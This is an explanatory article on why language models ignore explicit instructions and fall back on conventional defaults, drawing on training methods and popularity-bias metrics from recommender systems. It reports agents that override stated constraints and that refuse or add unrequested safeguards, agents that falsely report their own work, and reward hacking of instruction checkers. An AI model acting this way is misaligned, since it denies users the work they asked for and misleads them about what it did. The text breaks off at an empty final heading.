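# Why language models override explicit instructions in favour of common conventions

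## How language models acquire defaults and learn to follow instructions

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting it one piece at a time. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models trained further to answer requests, and they usually do what users ask. But when a user asks for something unusual, they sometimes produce the conventional version instead.

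The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs, ordered by size, from one of three pegs to another. The player moves one disc at a time and can never put a larger disc on a smaller one. The puzzle is a standard exercise in programming courses. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that received a similar-looking puzzle with the added sentence "this is not a Tower of Hanoi problem". The model took the sentence for a typing error and solved the Tower of Hanoi.

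The user's sentence is an explicit constraint, a requirement that the user has stated. The Tower of Hanoi solution is the default, which is what a model produces when the user states no constraint on that point. An override is output that follows the default instead of an explicit constraint that the model had registered and could have met. The same conflict arises with rare programming languages and old versions of software libraries. Defaults and the ability to follow instructions come largely from different stages of training.

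### Next-token prediction

The first and longest stage is pretraining. Developers collect a vast amount of text, cut it into tokens (words or fragments of words) and train a neural network to predict each token from the ones before it. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes the probability of a whole text as a product of these predictions:

$$P(w_1 w_2 \cdots w_T) = P(w_1)\; P(w_2 \mid w_1)\; P(w_3 \mid w_1 w_2) \cdots P(w_T \mid w_1 \cdots w_{T-1})$$

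Here $w_1$ is the first token, $w_2$ the second and $w_T$ the last. The probabilities depend on the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. For each token, the penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The penalty is 0 for a probability of 1, about 0.7 for a probability of 0.5, and about 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. Training changes the parameters to reduce the average penalty.

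A model minimises its average training penalty by reproducing the frequencies in the training text. Suppose that Python code follows a certain kind of request 95 times in 100, and code in other languages follows it 5 times. If the model gives Python a probability of $p$, its average penalty is $-0.95 \log p - 0.05 \log(1-p)$, which is lowest when $p$ is 0.95. The penalty does not depend on which language would serve the person best.

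How software picks tokens from these probabilities can strengthen the tendency. Python appears in about 95 answers out of 100 if the software draws at random, but in all 100 if it always takes the most probable token (greedy decoding).

A language model's predictions depend on the preceding text, which is why instructions can affect them. If a request includes the word "Fortran", the predictions reflect what usually follows requests for Fortran in the training text. The training text contains many examples of what follows a common instruction. But a description of a puzzle with pegs and discs, along with a statement that it is not the Tower of Hanoi, must be nearly unique. The model has to generalise from similar passages, and nearly all of those are about the Tower of Hanoi.

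### Instruction tuning

Pretraining produces a base model, which makes a poor assistant. When Lambert gives a base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it supplies George W. Bush and then continues with the governor of Florida, an executive order and a note on the calendar for 2009. This is a reasonable enough continuation of web text. A base model asked for a tiramisu recipe may well produce a request for a cake recipe, because web text also includes lists of requests.

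Instruction tuning, also known as supervised fine-tuning, corrects this by means of examples. Developers assemble pairs of instructions and good responses, and continue training on those pairs alone. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, state the goal as minimising

$$-\frac{\log P(a_1 \mid q_1) + \log P(a_2 \mid q_2) + \cdots + \log P(a_k \mid q_k)}{k}$$

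over $k$ pairs, where $q_1$ is the first instruction, $a_1$ the response to it, and so on. It is the same penalty as in pretraining, except that it usually counts only the tokens of the response, so that the model learns to write answers and not questions. Special markers show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. The number of examples has grown a good deal: Lambert puts it at roughly ten thousand for OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022 and about a million for Tülu 3, an open model of 2024.

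Instruction tuning changes the network's parameters, and *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) describes the effect as skewing next-token probabilities towards patterns of instruction following. Hewitt and colleagues argue that a base model already holds much of the link between instructions and suitable responses, and that tuning mainly draws it out. Lambert holds a similar view of light tuning but doesn't think this holds for the strongest recent models, whose developers spend a growing share of their computing power on later stages of training. The boundary between instruction tuning and earlier training has also blurred. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), which documents the full development of one open family of models, includes instruction data in "midtraining", a stage before instruction tuning proper.

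Instruction tuning trains a model to imitate example responses, which probably limits how much it can change the model's defaults. In an ordinary training example, the usual answer is also the correct one, so a model can fit thousands of examples without having to follow an instruction that conflicts with a default.

### Training on human preferences

For many requests nobody can write down the single best answer, but people can say which of two answers they like better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used for the first ChatGPT, turns such comparisons into training. Raters see two responses to the same prompt and choose one. From many of these choices developers train a second network, the reward model, which gives a score $r(x, y)$ to any response $y$ to a prompt $x$. In the standard version the chance that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the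 gap between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2))}}$$

When the reward model gives two responses equal scores, it predicts that a person is equally likely to prefer either one. If the scores differ by 2, it predicts about an 88 per cent chance that the person will prefer the higher-scoring response. The language model then writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more probable.

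The reward model is only a stand-in for people, and a language model can learn to score well on it in ways that no rater would want. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the model they started with:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x, y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

In this formula, $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting model. The term $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much their probabilities differ, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for that difference.

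The problem's exact solution gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, so the starting model's probabilities always affect the result. If the starting model makes the usual answer 1,000 times more likely than the one the user asked for, the requested answer needs a score about $6.9\beta$ higher ($\beta \ln 1000$) to become equally likely. Real training only approximates this, but the solution gives a fair idea of how a habit from pretraining can persist despite training against it.

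The effect of preference training depends on what raters notice. Lambert credits it mainly with improving style, meaning tone, structure and warmth. Unlike instruction tuning, it also scores a response as a whole and shows the model what to avoid. If raters mark down answers that break a stated condition, the model becomes more likely to respect such conditions. It becomes less likely to do so if raters miss the breach and reward a fluent, familiar answer. Preference training can also weaken instruction following as a side effect. The *AMALIA Technical Report* (2026), on an open model for European Portuguese, describes a first round that improved the model overall but made it worse at following instructions. The developers had used direct preference optimisation, a form of preference training that needs no separate reward model, and they responded by adding preference pairs aimed at the weakness.

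### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

A program can check some answers without a rater, for example by comparing the result of a calculation with the known value or by running code against a set of tests. Developers call training on such checks reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, describes the difference from preference training as a change of judge, from a learned model to a program. The model writes several answers to each problem, the checker typically gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and an update makes the correct answers more likely. This cycle may repeat on the same problems hundreds of times.

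This method produced the reasoning models, which write a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 were its first large-scale successes. Many developers have since dropped the penalty for moving away from the starting model, so this stage can more easily undo old habits. It could also strengthen them, because much of the training material is mathematics and programming problems with standard solution methods.

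Reinforcement learning updates a model by comparing the scores of its attempts at a problem, so the model learns nothing when every attempt earns the same score. Lambert notes that developers often discard problems that the model always or never solves. A model that never tries a rare option gets no reward for it, even if the checker would have scored it highly.

A program can check whether a response follows some instructions by counting words, looking for a required keyword or testing the format. *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a line of research that uses such checks as rewards. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *VerIF*, combine them with verdicts from a large reasoning model and report that the gains extend to constraints absent from the training. This is the most direct way of training compliance so far, but the model learns to satisfy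 what the checker tests. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, warn that a response can pass every check while barely answering the request, and that training on the checks can raise compliance while the answers get worse.

Developers combine these stages in different ways. Ettinger and colleagues made three kinds of model from the same base. Think, which writes out its reasoning, and Instruct, which answers directly, both went through instruction tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning, in that order. RL-Zero went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. Several laboratories now train a set of specialist models and then merge their skills into one model. Pretraining, midtraining and a stage for longer documents together still took up about 47 of the 56 days of work on the 32-billion-parameter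 Think model.

### The long tail

In pretraining, a model learns to reproduce the frequencies in its training text, and these are very uneven for most things people write about. The table below shows a typical distribution, using invented numbers for 10,000 program files in 110 languages.

| Languages | Files per language | Files in total | Share of all files |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Most common language | 5,000 | 5,000 | 50% |
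| Second | 2,000 | 2,000 | 20% |
| Third | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10% |
| Next 7 languages | 200 | 1,400 | 14% |
| Remaining 100 languages | 6 | 600 | 6% |

Three languages account for 80 per cent of the files. The bottom row is the long tail, the many options that are each rare. It contains more than nine-tenths of the languages but only 6 per cent of the files. A model trained on this collection would see the most common language more than 800 times as often as any one language in the tail. But if requests followed the same pattern, about one in seventeen would be for a language in the tail.

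Exposure, which is how often something occurs in a model's training data, is easy to confuse with popularity, which is how widely people use it or attend to it. Researchers can measure popularity by downloads or page views, for example. The two are usually correlated, but a tool can have many users who write little about it. Few developers publish their training data, so researchers often have to use popularity as a proxy for exposure.

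### Recommender systems and the pull of popular items

Designers of recommender systems have struggled with the long tail for much longer than makers of language models have. A recommender system is software that suggests items, such as films, songs or products, based on what the user and others have watched, bought or rated. It is largely meant to help people find things they would not have found themselves, but many systems keep suggesting well-known items. This is called popularity bias, which means choosing popular options more often than the task or the user's wishes warrant.

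*A survey on popularity bias in recommender systems* (Klimashevskaia, Jannach and colleagues, 2023) explains how this bias arises. Popular items have more recorded purchases, clicks and ratings, so a system that learns from those records has more evidence in their favour. Even a simple list of goods "frequently bought together" favours best-sellers, because they appear in so many baskets. People then see and buy the suggested items more often, and the new purchases enter the data for the next round of training, which increases the popular items' lead.

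Designers have commercial reasons to care about this. Customers learn little when a shop suggests something famous, and the shop gains little from promoting a product they would have bought anyway. Fairness is also a concern, for instance when a music service leaves lesser-known artists with no audience. But Klimashevskaia and colleagues do not regard popular suggestions as a fault in themselves, because popular items are often good and are a sensible first guess when a system knows nothing about a new user.

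A language model's default has much the same justification as a recommender system's reliance on popularity. If someone asks for a script without naming a language, the most widely used one is a reasonable choice. The comparison no longer holds once the user names a language. A recommender system has to infer what people want from their past behaviour, but this user has stated it in the prompt, so the model no longer needs popularity as a guide.

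Why do models sometimes follow the default even then, despite an explicit instruction? And do they do so more often when the requested option is rarer, as pretraining frequencies would suggest?

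## When ignoring an instruction counts as an override

A user asks for a script in Fortran and gets one in Python. The model may have followed its default against the instruction, it may know too little Fortran to write the script, or it may no longer receive the early part of a long conversation where the user named the language. According to OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for model behaviour, ChatGPT cuts conversations that grow too long for the model, and the user may not be aware of it. The user sees the same Python script in all three cases, but more training on Fortran would be the obvious remedy only if the model knew too little of the language.

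### The four conditions

Ignoring an instruction counts as an override only if all four conditions hold: the user stated the constraint, the model registered it, the model could have met it, and the output matches the default.

| Condition that fails | What happened instead | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The user stated the constraint | The model filled a gap | The user wants Fortran but asks only for "a script" |
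| The model registered it | Misreading | The user names Fortran, but the model takes the word for part of a file name |
| The model could have met it | Inability | The model cannot write working Fortran and falls back on Python |
| The output matches the default | Unrelated error | The model writes C, although it uses Python when nobody names a language |

Two of these are fairly easy to check. The prompt shows whether the user stated the constraint. To find the default, a researcher can give the model the same task without the constraint, preferably many times, and see what it produces.

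It is harder to tell whether the model registered the constraint. The best evidence is the model restating it while working. In the Tower of Hanoi case, the model discussed the user's sentence before dismissing it as a typing error, so it had clearly registered the constraint. Jang and colleagues, who described that case, use a score that counts only responses whose reasoning shows that the model noticed the changed condition. But many models answer without visible reasoning. A researcher can ask such a model afterwards what the constraint was, but a correct reply shows only that the model can find the constraint when asked.

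Ability is also difficult to establish. If a model writes the script in Fortran in three attempts out of ten, it can do it, so inability probably doesn't explain the other seven. Ten failures in a row don't prove that it can't, because a strong default could also cause them. Researchers can test ability better by removing the conflict between the instruction and the default. If they supply the first half of a Fortran program and the model completes it correctly, the model knows Fortran, and its default more likely caused the earlier failures. Some cases fall between following an instruction and overriding it. For example, a model may write a Python program that generates the code in the requested language, which satisfies a constraint on the output even though the model worked in its default language.

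### Asking for the wrong answer

Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, designed a test that takes ability into account. They gave five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3.5, from 0.8 billion to 27 billion parameters, the same questions under two instructions. Under the standard instruction, the model had to give the correct option in a multiple-choice question, the sentiment of a text (positive or negative) or the answer to an arithmetic problem. Under the non-standard instruction, it had to give an incorrect option, the opposite sentiment or twice the answer. They used three datasets for each task and three wordings of each instruction, and averaged the results over the wordings.

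Their main measure is the Instruction-Following Failure Rate (IFFR):

$$\text{IFFR} = P(\hat{y}^{\text{ns}} = y \mid \hat{y}^{\text{s}} = y) = \frac{|\{\hat{y}^{\text{s}} = y\} \cap \{\hat{y}^{\text{ns}} = y\}|}{|\{\hat{y}^{\text{s}} = y\}|}$$

Here $y$ is the true answer, $\hat{y}^{\text{s}}$ is the model's answer under the standard instruction and $\hat{y}^{\text{ns}}$ is its answer under the non-standard one. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly under the standard instruction. If it gives the same correct answer to 60 of those 80 when told to give a wrong one, its failure rate is 75 per cent. The other 20 questions are excluded because a weak model would often answer them wrongly by mistake and so appear to follow the instruction.

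The table shows the failure rate, as a percentage, on one dataset from each task. RACE-Middle has reading-comprehension questions for middle-school pupils, Rotten Tomatoes has snippets of film reviews, and MultiArith has arithmetic word problems.

| Parameters | RACE-Middle | Rotten Tomatoes | MultiArith |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.8 billion | 95.72 | 93.57 | 60.69 |
| 2 billion | 97.97 | 84.14 | 21.51 |
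| 4 billion | 80.74 | 36.83 | 19.91 |
| 9 billion | 25.09 | 49.92 | 5.19 |
| 27 billion | 4.15 | 8.63 | 17.73 |

The smallest model was supposed to avoid the correct option on RACE-Middle questions that it had answered correctly under the standard instruction, but it still picked that option almost every time. Random guessing among the four options would have picked it only 25 per cent of the time, so the model was still doing the usual task rather than just being confused by the instruction. The largest model almost always complied.

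MultiArith is the exception. Between 9 billion and 27 billion parameters, ordinary accuracy rose from 78 to 97 per cent, but the failure rate also rose, from 5.19 to 17.73 per cent. The dataset has only 180 problems, so the higher rate amounts to about 31 undoubled answers out of 175, and it varied considerably with the wording of the instruction. The largest model's failure rate was below 6 per cent on the other two arithmetic datasets. The MultiArith result is a reason not to assume that larger models always comply better, but it is too isolated to suggest that the trend reverses.

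The wording of the instruction mattered most for mid-sized models. On a dataset of sentences from financial news, the 9-billion-parameter model failed 57 per cent of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 47 points across three wordings. The spread could be that wide only if the model followed one wording almost every time and mostly ignored another. An average over wordings can therefore hide a model's ability to follow the instruction.

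The failure rate in Farajidizaji and Raina's test is best read as an upper limit on overrides, because some failures may come from inability. The constraint is in the prompt, a failure is defined as an output that matches the default, and the rate leaves out questions the model could not answer in the first place. But solving a problem and then changing the answer takes two steps, and the models had little room to do both. Farajidizaji and Raina switched off the models' reasoning mode, and for multiple-choice questions they looked only at which of the four letters the model rated most probable as its first token. A small model might manage each step separately and still fail to combine them in a single token. The score also doesn't show whether the model registered the instruction. Farajidizaji and Raina accept that it shows when models fail and not why.

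"Choose a wrong answer" is also an imperfect substitute for an unusual convention. It is practical because the default is certain and a program can score the result. But a person who asks for Fortran still wants a correct program, whereas this instruction asks the model to be wrong, which most of its training has discouraged for reasons unrelated to popularity. A reluctance to give false answers would produce the same score as a preference for common ones. Doubling the answer is closer to a harmless convention, but the model still has to find the usual answer before altering it, while a model writing Fortran has to depart from the usual answer from the first line. The experiment also doesn't vary how rare the requested behaviour is. It is good evidence that models can be competent at a task and still fail to follow an instruction about it, and that in one model family the problem is smaller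 in larger models. It doesn't show how the same models would treat a rare language or an old library.

### Overrides in real coding sessions

Requests in ordinary work are less artificial, but logs of them provide weaker evidence about causes. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 20,574 sessions between developers and coding agents, which are language models that can edit files and run commands. The sessions came from 1,639 projects whose developers had made their logs public. Some developers used an agent inside a code editor, and others used one through a command line.

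The study counts a failure only if the developer objected to it or corrected it in the conversation. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 read every session and picked out 29,896 possible episodes. In a second pass, it discarded those the quoted conversation did not support, which left 16,118. Two people checked 200 of these and judged 93 per cent genuine. GPT-5.4 then labelled each episode with what went wrong and why.

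The most common problem, in 38.33 per cent of the failure episodes, was that the agent violated a constraint the developer had stated. One developer wanted a small database change to allow empty values in a single column, and the agent turned it into a full migration procedure. Other agents kept asking for confirmation after the developer had told them to stop. In a further 26.95 per cent, the agent misread what the developer wanted, often because the request left something open. One developer asked for pagination, apparently expecting a way to move to the next page, and got a page that loads more items as the user scrolls. Nobody had told the agent which kind to build, so this counts as a filled gap.

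The cause closest to an override is the one Tang and colleagues call "default-driven override". It applies when an agent follows its usual behaviour or general good practice instead of a preference the developer has specifically stated. In some episodes, the agent refused to use an available model because its own knowledge was out of date. In others, developers asked for minimal scripts and the agent added checks for data they had already validated. The label covers 2.44 per cent of all episodes, or about 390.

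Defaults probably cause more than one failure in forty. Another 36.49 per cent of failures are labelled "instruction-following failure", which means that the agent ignored a clear instruction and the log contains no explanation. Agents seldom state that they chose the common option over the instruction, so many of these failures are probably overrides. The cause of a further 26.85 per cent could not be determined.

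The labels are also unreliable. In a sample of 100 episodes, GPT-5.4 matched the agreed human judgement of the cause in 72 per cent, and the two human judges had initially agreed with each other in only 65 per cent. A sample of that size would contain two or three default-driven overrides, too few to show how accurate this label is. At least one published example doesn't fit the definition. A developer asked an agent to deploy some code, and the agent joined its commands with "&&", which that version of the PowerShell command line does not accept. The agent made a common assumption that was wrong for this machine, but the developer had said nothing about the command line in the quoted conversation, so the agent didn't override a stated preference.

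The 2.44 per cent figure suggests that some overrides leave recognisable signs in real logs and that developers object to them, but the true share could be higher or lower. We can also learn little from it about how agents handle rare requests, because most instructions in these sessions were probably ordinary. A study of rare requests would need to count all of them, including those the agents handled well.

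From February 2025 to April 2026, failures per user message fell, but a growing share of them were violations of stated constraints. Within a session, constraint violations and faulty code occurred together less often than chance would predict. Both results fit Farajidizaji and Raina's finding that the ability to do a task is partly separate from the ability to follow instructions about it. Tang and colleagues suggest that training may reward working code more readily than respect for the developer's constraints, which are harder to measure.

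### Gradual forgetting

An agent may follow an instruction at first and then lose track of it. Tang and colleagues attribute 4.30 per cent of episodes in the logs to the agent failing to carry forward earlier context, as when it returned to a visual style the developer had already replaced. Forgetting and overriding can look identical on a single occasion, but they should differ over time. An agent can follow a default instead of the instruction on its first attempt, while forgetting should get worse as the work goes on.

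Many projects contain a file of standing instructions, which a coding agent reads when a session begins. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) put a rule in such a file requiring every new or changed function (a named block of code) to begin with the comment "// @tracked". He ran 1,650 sessions with Anthropic's agent Claude Code, mostly using the model Sonnet 4.6, and a program checked each of the 16,050 functions that the agent wrote. In sessions without the instruction file, none of the 1,669 functions had the comment. The agent's default was therefore to leave it out, and every comment was a response to the instruction.

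With the file in place, the agent added the comment to 60 to 68 per cent of functions in the main comparisons. McMillan varied the length of the file from 25 to 500 lines, the position of the rule within it and the number of instruction files, and in some sessions added a second file that contradicted the rule. None of these changes had a detectable effect. The statistics are evidence against an effect of length or contradiction, but a small effect of position or number of files remains possible.

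Within a session, the odds of compliance fell by an average of about 5.6 per cent with each further function. If an agent starts with an 80 per cent chance of adding the comment (odds of 4 to 1), then after ten more functions the odds are $4 \times 0.944^{10} \approx 2.2$, or a chance of about 69 per cent. McMillan noticed this pattern during the analysis and had not planned to test for it, so the result needs to be replicated. The pattern also depended heavily on the task. The odds fell by about 17 per cent with each function when agents built an analytics page, but showed no steady decline when they added a login system.

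Forgetting cannot explain all the omissions. One task required only a single function, so there were no earlier functions during which the agent could forget the instruction, yet it still left out the comment about 17 per cent of the time. In longer sessions the first omission typically came at the fourth function, but the agent still added the comment to 55 per cent of the functions after that. Since the comment never appears without the instruction, the instruction must still have been affecting the model. In a tenth of the sessions the agent mentioned the rule and then left the comment out of 28 per cent of its functions. These omissions come close to meeting all four conditions, because the rule was in the file, following it took one line, and the model had shown that it had registered the rule.

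A function that lacks a requested comment is a weaker example of an override than Python in place of Fortran. The comment would be missing whether the model lost track of the instruction or followed a default. When a user asks for Fortran, a model that merely lost track of the language would have no particular reason to write good Python unless Python was its default. Instructions that replace one definite option with another therefore give clearer evidence about defaults than instructions to add something. They also separate the two explanations better if the researcher checks the first response, before the model has had time to lose track of the instruction.

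### Departures with a good reason

A model should sometimes depart from what the user wrote. OpenAI's Model Spec bases its rules for these cases on a ranking of instructions called the chain of command, which *Our approach to the Model Spec* places at the core of the document. OpenAI's fixed rules come first, then the instructions of the company that built the application, then the user's. Guidelines come last, and a user can change them even by implication. For example, someone who asks for a realistic pirate has accepted some swearing.

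The 2025 text of the *Model Spec* says that when a request is ambiguous, the model should assume the user wants what an average, reasonable person would want. But such assumptions "must never override explicit or implicit instructions" from higher in the ranking. By that rule, a model asked for Fortran should write Fortran. OpenAI acknowledges that its released models do not yet fully behave as the document intends. It has also built a set of 596 test prompts covering 225 points in the document, and gives the duty to follow all applicable instructions as an example of such a point.

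Mistaken instructions are harder to classify. The document allows a model to set aside any instruction it suspects is mistaken, for instance because the user forgot a "not". Suppose someone writes "delete the files I need" but means the files they don't need. A model that keeps the needed files has gone against the words and followed convention, but this is not an override, because the user never had the requirement that the words express. However, the model cannot be sure of this at the time. In the Tower of Hanoi case, a model made the same kind of guess and was wrong.

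Guessing that an instruction is a mistake is more reasonable when a slip is more likely than a sincere but unusual request. A user can easily leave out a "not", but hardly anyone types "this is not a Tower of Hanoi problem" by accident, because the sentence has no purpose except to rule out the familiar puzzle. The more trouble a user has taken to state an odd constraint, the weaker the case for treating it as an error. OpenAI says that if the user's intent is unclear, the model should state its assumptions or ask a question as appropriate, and should lean towards asking before any action that could be costly. A model that suspects a typing error in a puzzle can solve the familiar version and mention the suspicion in one sentence, so that the user can correct the model if it guessed wrong. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an update of August 2026 clarified how models should handle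 false or unsupported premises.

An unsafe request can meet all four conditions if "could have met it" refers only to skill. In one *Model Spec* example, an operator allows a library assistant to print any book in full. When a user asks for the text of a book, the approved response is to decline and offer a summary, because a rule on authors' rights ranks higher. The model had the skill to produce the text, but the rule did not allow it. It makes sense to read the third condition as "could have met it within the rules that rank above the user", so that a refusal of this kind does not count as an override.

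What looks like caution can also be habit. A teacher of computer security might ask for a login page with a deliberate flaw for students to find, and get a page with the flaw fixed. If a higher rule forbids the exercise, the model has refused part of the request and should say so. Otherwise, it has overridden an explicit constraint by writing the usual secure page. To help distinguish caution from habit, researchers can give the model harmless constraints that are just as unusual. If it readily follows them, it was probably responding to the danger when it fixed the flaw. If it ignores them too, it is more likely to be following its defaults.

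A model can disagree with an instruction without overriding it. If it tells the user that Fortran is a poor choice for the job but still writes the script in Fortran, the output meets the constraint. OpenAI encourages this, comparing the model to a conscientious employee who may object politely but respects the user's final decision. Arguing for Python and then delivering Python is still an override, but an open one does less harm because the user can object at once. Overrides are most harmful when the model falsely reports that it has complied. Tang and colleagues found that agents gave a false account of their own work in 22.58 per cent of the failures they studied. In more than a quarter of those cases, the agent had also violated a constraint the developer had stated.

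## Measuring popularity and bias towards it

If pretraining frequencies cause overrides, the option a model substitutes should usually be more popular than the one the user requested. Testing this requires a measure of each option's popularity and a rule for deciding when choosing a popular option counts as bias.

Suppose a developer asks for a chart made with a little-known plotting library, and the model uses Matplotlib, the best-known one for Python. Download counts measure how popular each library is among programmers, and counts of each name in the training text measure how often the model saw it in training. The model's preference can differ from both, and is measured by how often it uses each library when the developer names neither. Asking the model which library is more popular measures something else, since it may correctly say Matplotlib and still use the other library when asked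 to.

### Popular choices and biased choices

A popular choice is biased only relative to some standard. Klimashevskaia and colleagues found no agreed definition of popularity bias in research on recommender systems. They propose that a system has this bias when its focus on popular items is strong enough to "limit the value of the system or create harm" for someone involved.

*Large Language Models as Recommender Systems* (Lichtenberg, Buchholz and Schwöbel, 2024) measures popularity bias against each person's past taste. A system is biased only if its suggestions are more or less popular than what that person usually watches, so someone who mostly watches blockbusters should get blockbusters. A score of 0 means a match. A program that always suggested the most popular films scored 1.46. One that picked films at random scored −4.02, much further from what people actually watch, so treating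 all items equally is not a neutral baseline.

For a factual question, the correct answer is a better standard than past taste. For an explicit constraint, the standard is the request itself.

### Five measures on one small catalogue

*Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences* (Schirmer, Martynec and colleagues, 2026) shows that researchers use "popularity bias" to mean different things: how popular the recommended items are, how far the recommendations concentrate on a few items, and how much the recommended items differ in popularity from those in the user's history. An invented example shows how these measures differ. Ten developers have each used one library, and a system now recommends one library to each of them.

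| Library | Projects that use it | Developers who used it before | Times recommended |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 600 | 5 | 7 |
| B | 200 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 60 | 1 | 0 |
| E | 40 | 0 | 0 |

**Average recommendation popularity** is the mean popularity of the items in each user's list, averaged over users:

$$\text{ARP} = \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{u \in U} \frac{\sum_{i \in L_u} s(i)}{|L_u|}$$

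Here $U$ is the set of users, $L_u$ is the list that user $u$ receives and $s(i)$ is the popularity of item $i$. In the example, the formula gives $(7 \times 600 + 2 \times 200 + 1 \times 100)/10 = 470$. Schirmer and colleagues average over the distinct items recommended, which would give 300, so two studies can report different values for the same recommendations.

**The share of long-tail items** is the average fraction of each list that comes from the long tail, $T$:

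$$\text{APLT} = \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{u \in U} \frac{|L_u \cap T|}{|L_u|}$$

Measuring the share of long-tail items requires a choice of where the tail begins. In *Managing Popularity Bias in Recommender Systems with Personalized Re-ranking*, Abdollahpouri, Burke and Mobasher (2019) put the items that together receive 80 per cent of all ratings in the "short head" and the rest in the tail. By that rule, A and B are the head, and the share of long-tail items is 1 in 10.

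**Catalogue coverage** is the fraction of the catalogue that the system recommends at least once. In the example it is $3/5$, or 60 per cent.

**The Gini index**, which economists use for inequality of income, measures how unevenly the system distributes its recommendations:

$$\text{Gini} = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{n} (2k - n - 1)\, c_k}{n \sum_{k=1}^{n} c_k}$$

Here $c_k$ is the number of times the system recommends the $k$-th of $n$ items, ordered from least to most recommended. For counts of 0, 0, 1, 2 and 7, the result is $32/50 = 0.64$. An even spread gives 0, and recommending a single library all ten times gives 0.8, the maximum for five items.

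**Popularity lift** compares the recommendations with the users' own profiles, meaning the items they used before:

$$\text{PL} = \frac{\text{GAP}_q - \text{GAP}_p}{\text{GAP}_p}$$

$\text{GAP}_q$ is the average popularity of the items recommended to a group of users, and $\text{GAP}_p$ is the average popularity of the items in their profiles. The profiles in the example average $(5 \times 600 + 3 \times 200 + 100 + 60)/10 = 376$, so the lift is $(470 - 376)/376 = 0.25$. The system recommends libraries that are, on average, 25 per cent more popular than the ones these developers had chosen. A negative lift would mean that the recommendations were less popular.

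Suppose the system did the reverse and recommended E seven times, D twice and C once. Average popularity would fall from 470 to 50, but coverage and the Gini index would stay the same, because neither depends on which items are popular. However, Abdollahpouri, Burke and Mobasher advise against using average popularity alone. They found that algorithms with similar averages could differ greatly in how much of the long tail they recommended.

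Of the five measures, popularity lift is the closest to one that could measure overrides, because it compares what people get with what they chose. Abdollahpouri, Mansoury and colleagues (2020) used it on two sets of film ratings in *The Connection Between Popularity Bias, Calibration, and Fairness in Recommendation*, dividing users into ten groups by taste. The lift was highest for people who preferred obscure films. This is partly arithmetic, because if everyone receives the same list, people with obscure profiles start from a lower average popularity and so must have a higher lift.

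Lift is also unstable when a few items are vastly more popular than the rest. Library A alone contributes 4,200 of the 4,700 points behind the average of 470. Lichtenberg and colleagues show that real film ratings are so uneven that the average may never settle, however much data one collects. They therefore compare averages of logarithms:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i \in R} \ln s(i) \;-\; \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i \in H} \ln s(i)$$

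$R$ contains the recommended items and $H$ the items from the user's history. If we pool the ten developers, the difference is 0.34, so a typical recommended library is about 1.4 times ($e^{0.34}$) as popular as a typical one from the profiles. A move from 40 projects to 80 now counts as much as a move from 300 to 600. Schirmer and colleagues object that this measure depends on the size of the dataset, but if every count doubles, both averages rise by the same amount and the difference doesn't change. They also object, more soundly, that the averages can match even when the user likes both hits and obscure items and the system recommends only items in between.

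### How the evaluation can decide the result

Even with a fixed measure, the result depends on which items the system can choose from. In *Reproducing Popularity Bias in Recommendation*, Daniil, Cuper and colleagues (2024) investigated why three earlier papers on films, music and books had disagreed about popularity bias. They trained 11 algorithms on data from all three fields and evaluated each in the three ways the earlier papers had used. One measure was the correlation between an item's popularity and how often the algorithm recommended it.

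The table shows two of the algorithms. NMF summarises ratings using a few hidden factors, and ItemKNN suggests items similar to those a user already liked. The test ratings are the 20 per cent that the researchers held back from training.

| Algorithm and data | Any item allowed | Only items in the user's own test ratings | Only items the user had not rated in the training data |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
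| NMF, films | −0.05 | 0.80 | −0.05 |
| ItemKNN, music | 0.56 | 0.89 | −0.02 |

The same algorithm looks strongly biased in one column and unbiased in another. The values in the middle column are high for all 11 algorithms on all three datasets, mostly because of how the evaluation works. If a user has only eight items in the test ratings, the system recommends all eight. Popular items are in more people's test ratings, so they get more recommendations. Daniil and colleagues prefer the last column, which is closest to real use. Four of the algorithms favoured popular items under every method, so the evaluation alone doesn't explain the bias.

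Tests of language models can have the same flaw. If a researcher asks for a rare library and gives the model only popular alternatives, every failure will look like a preference for popular libraries.

### Famous wrong answers

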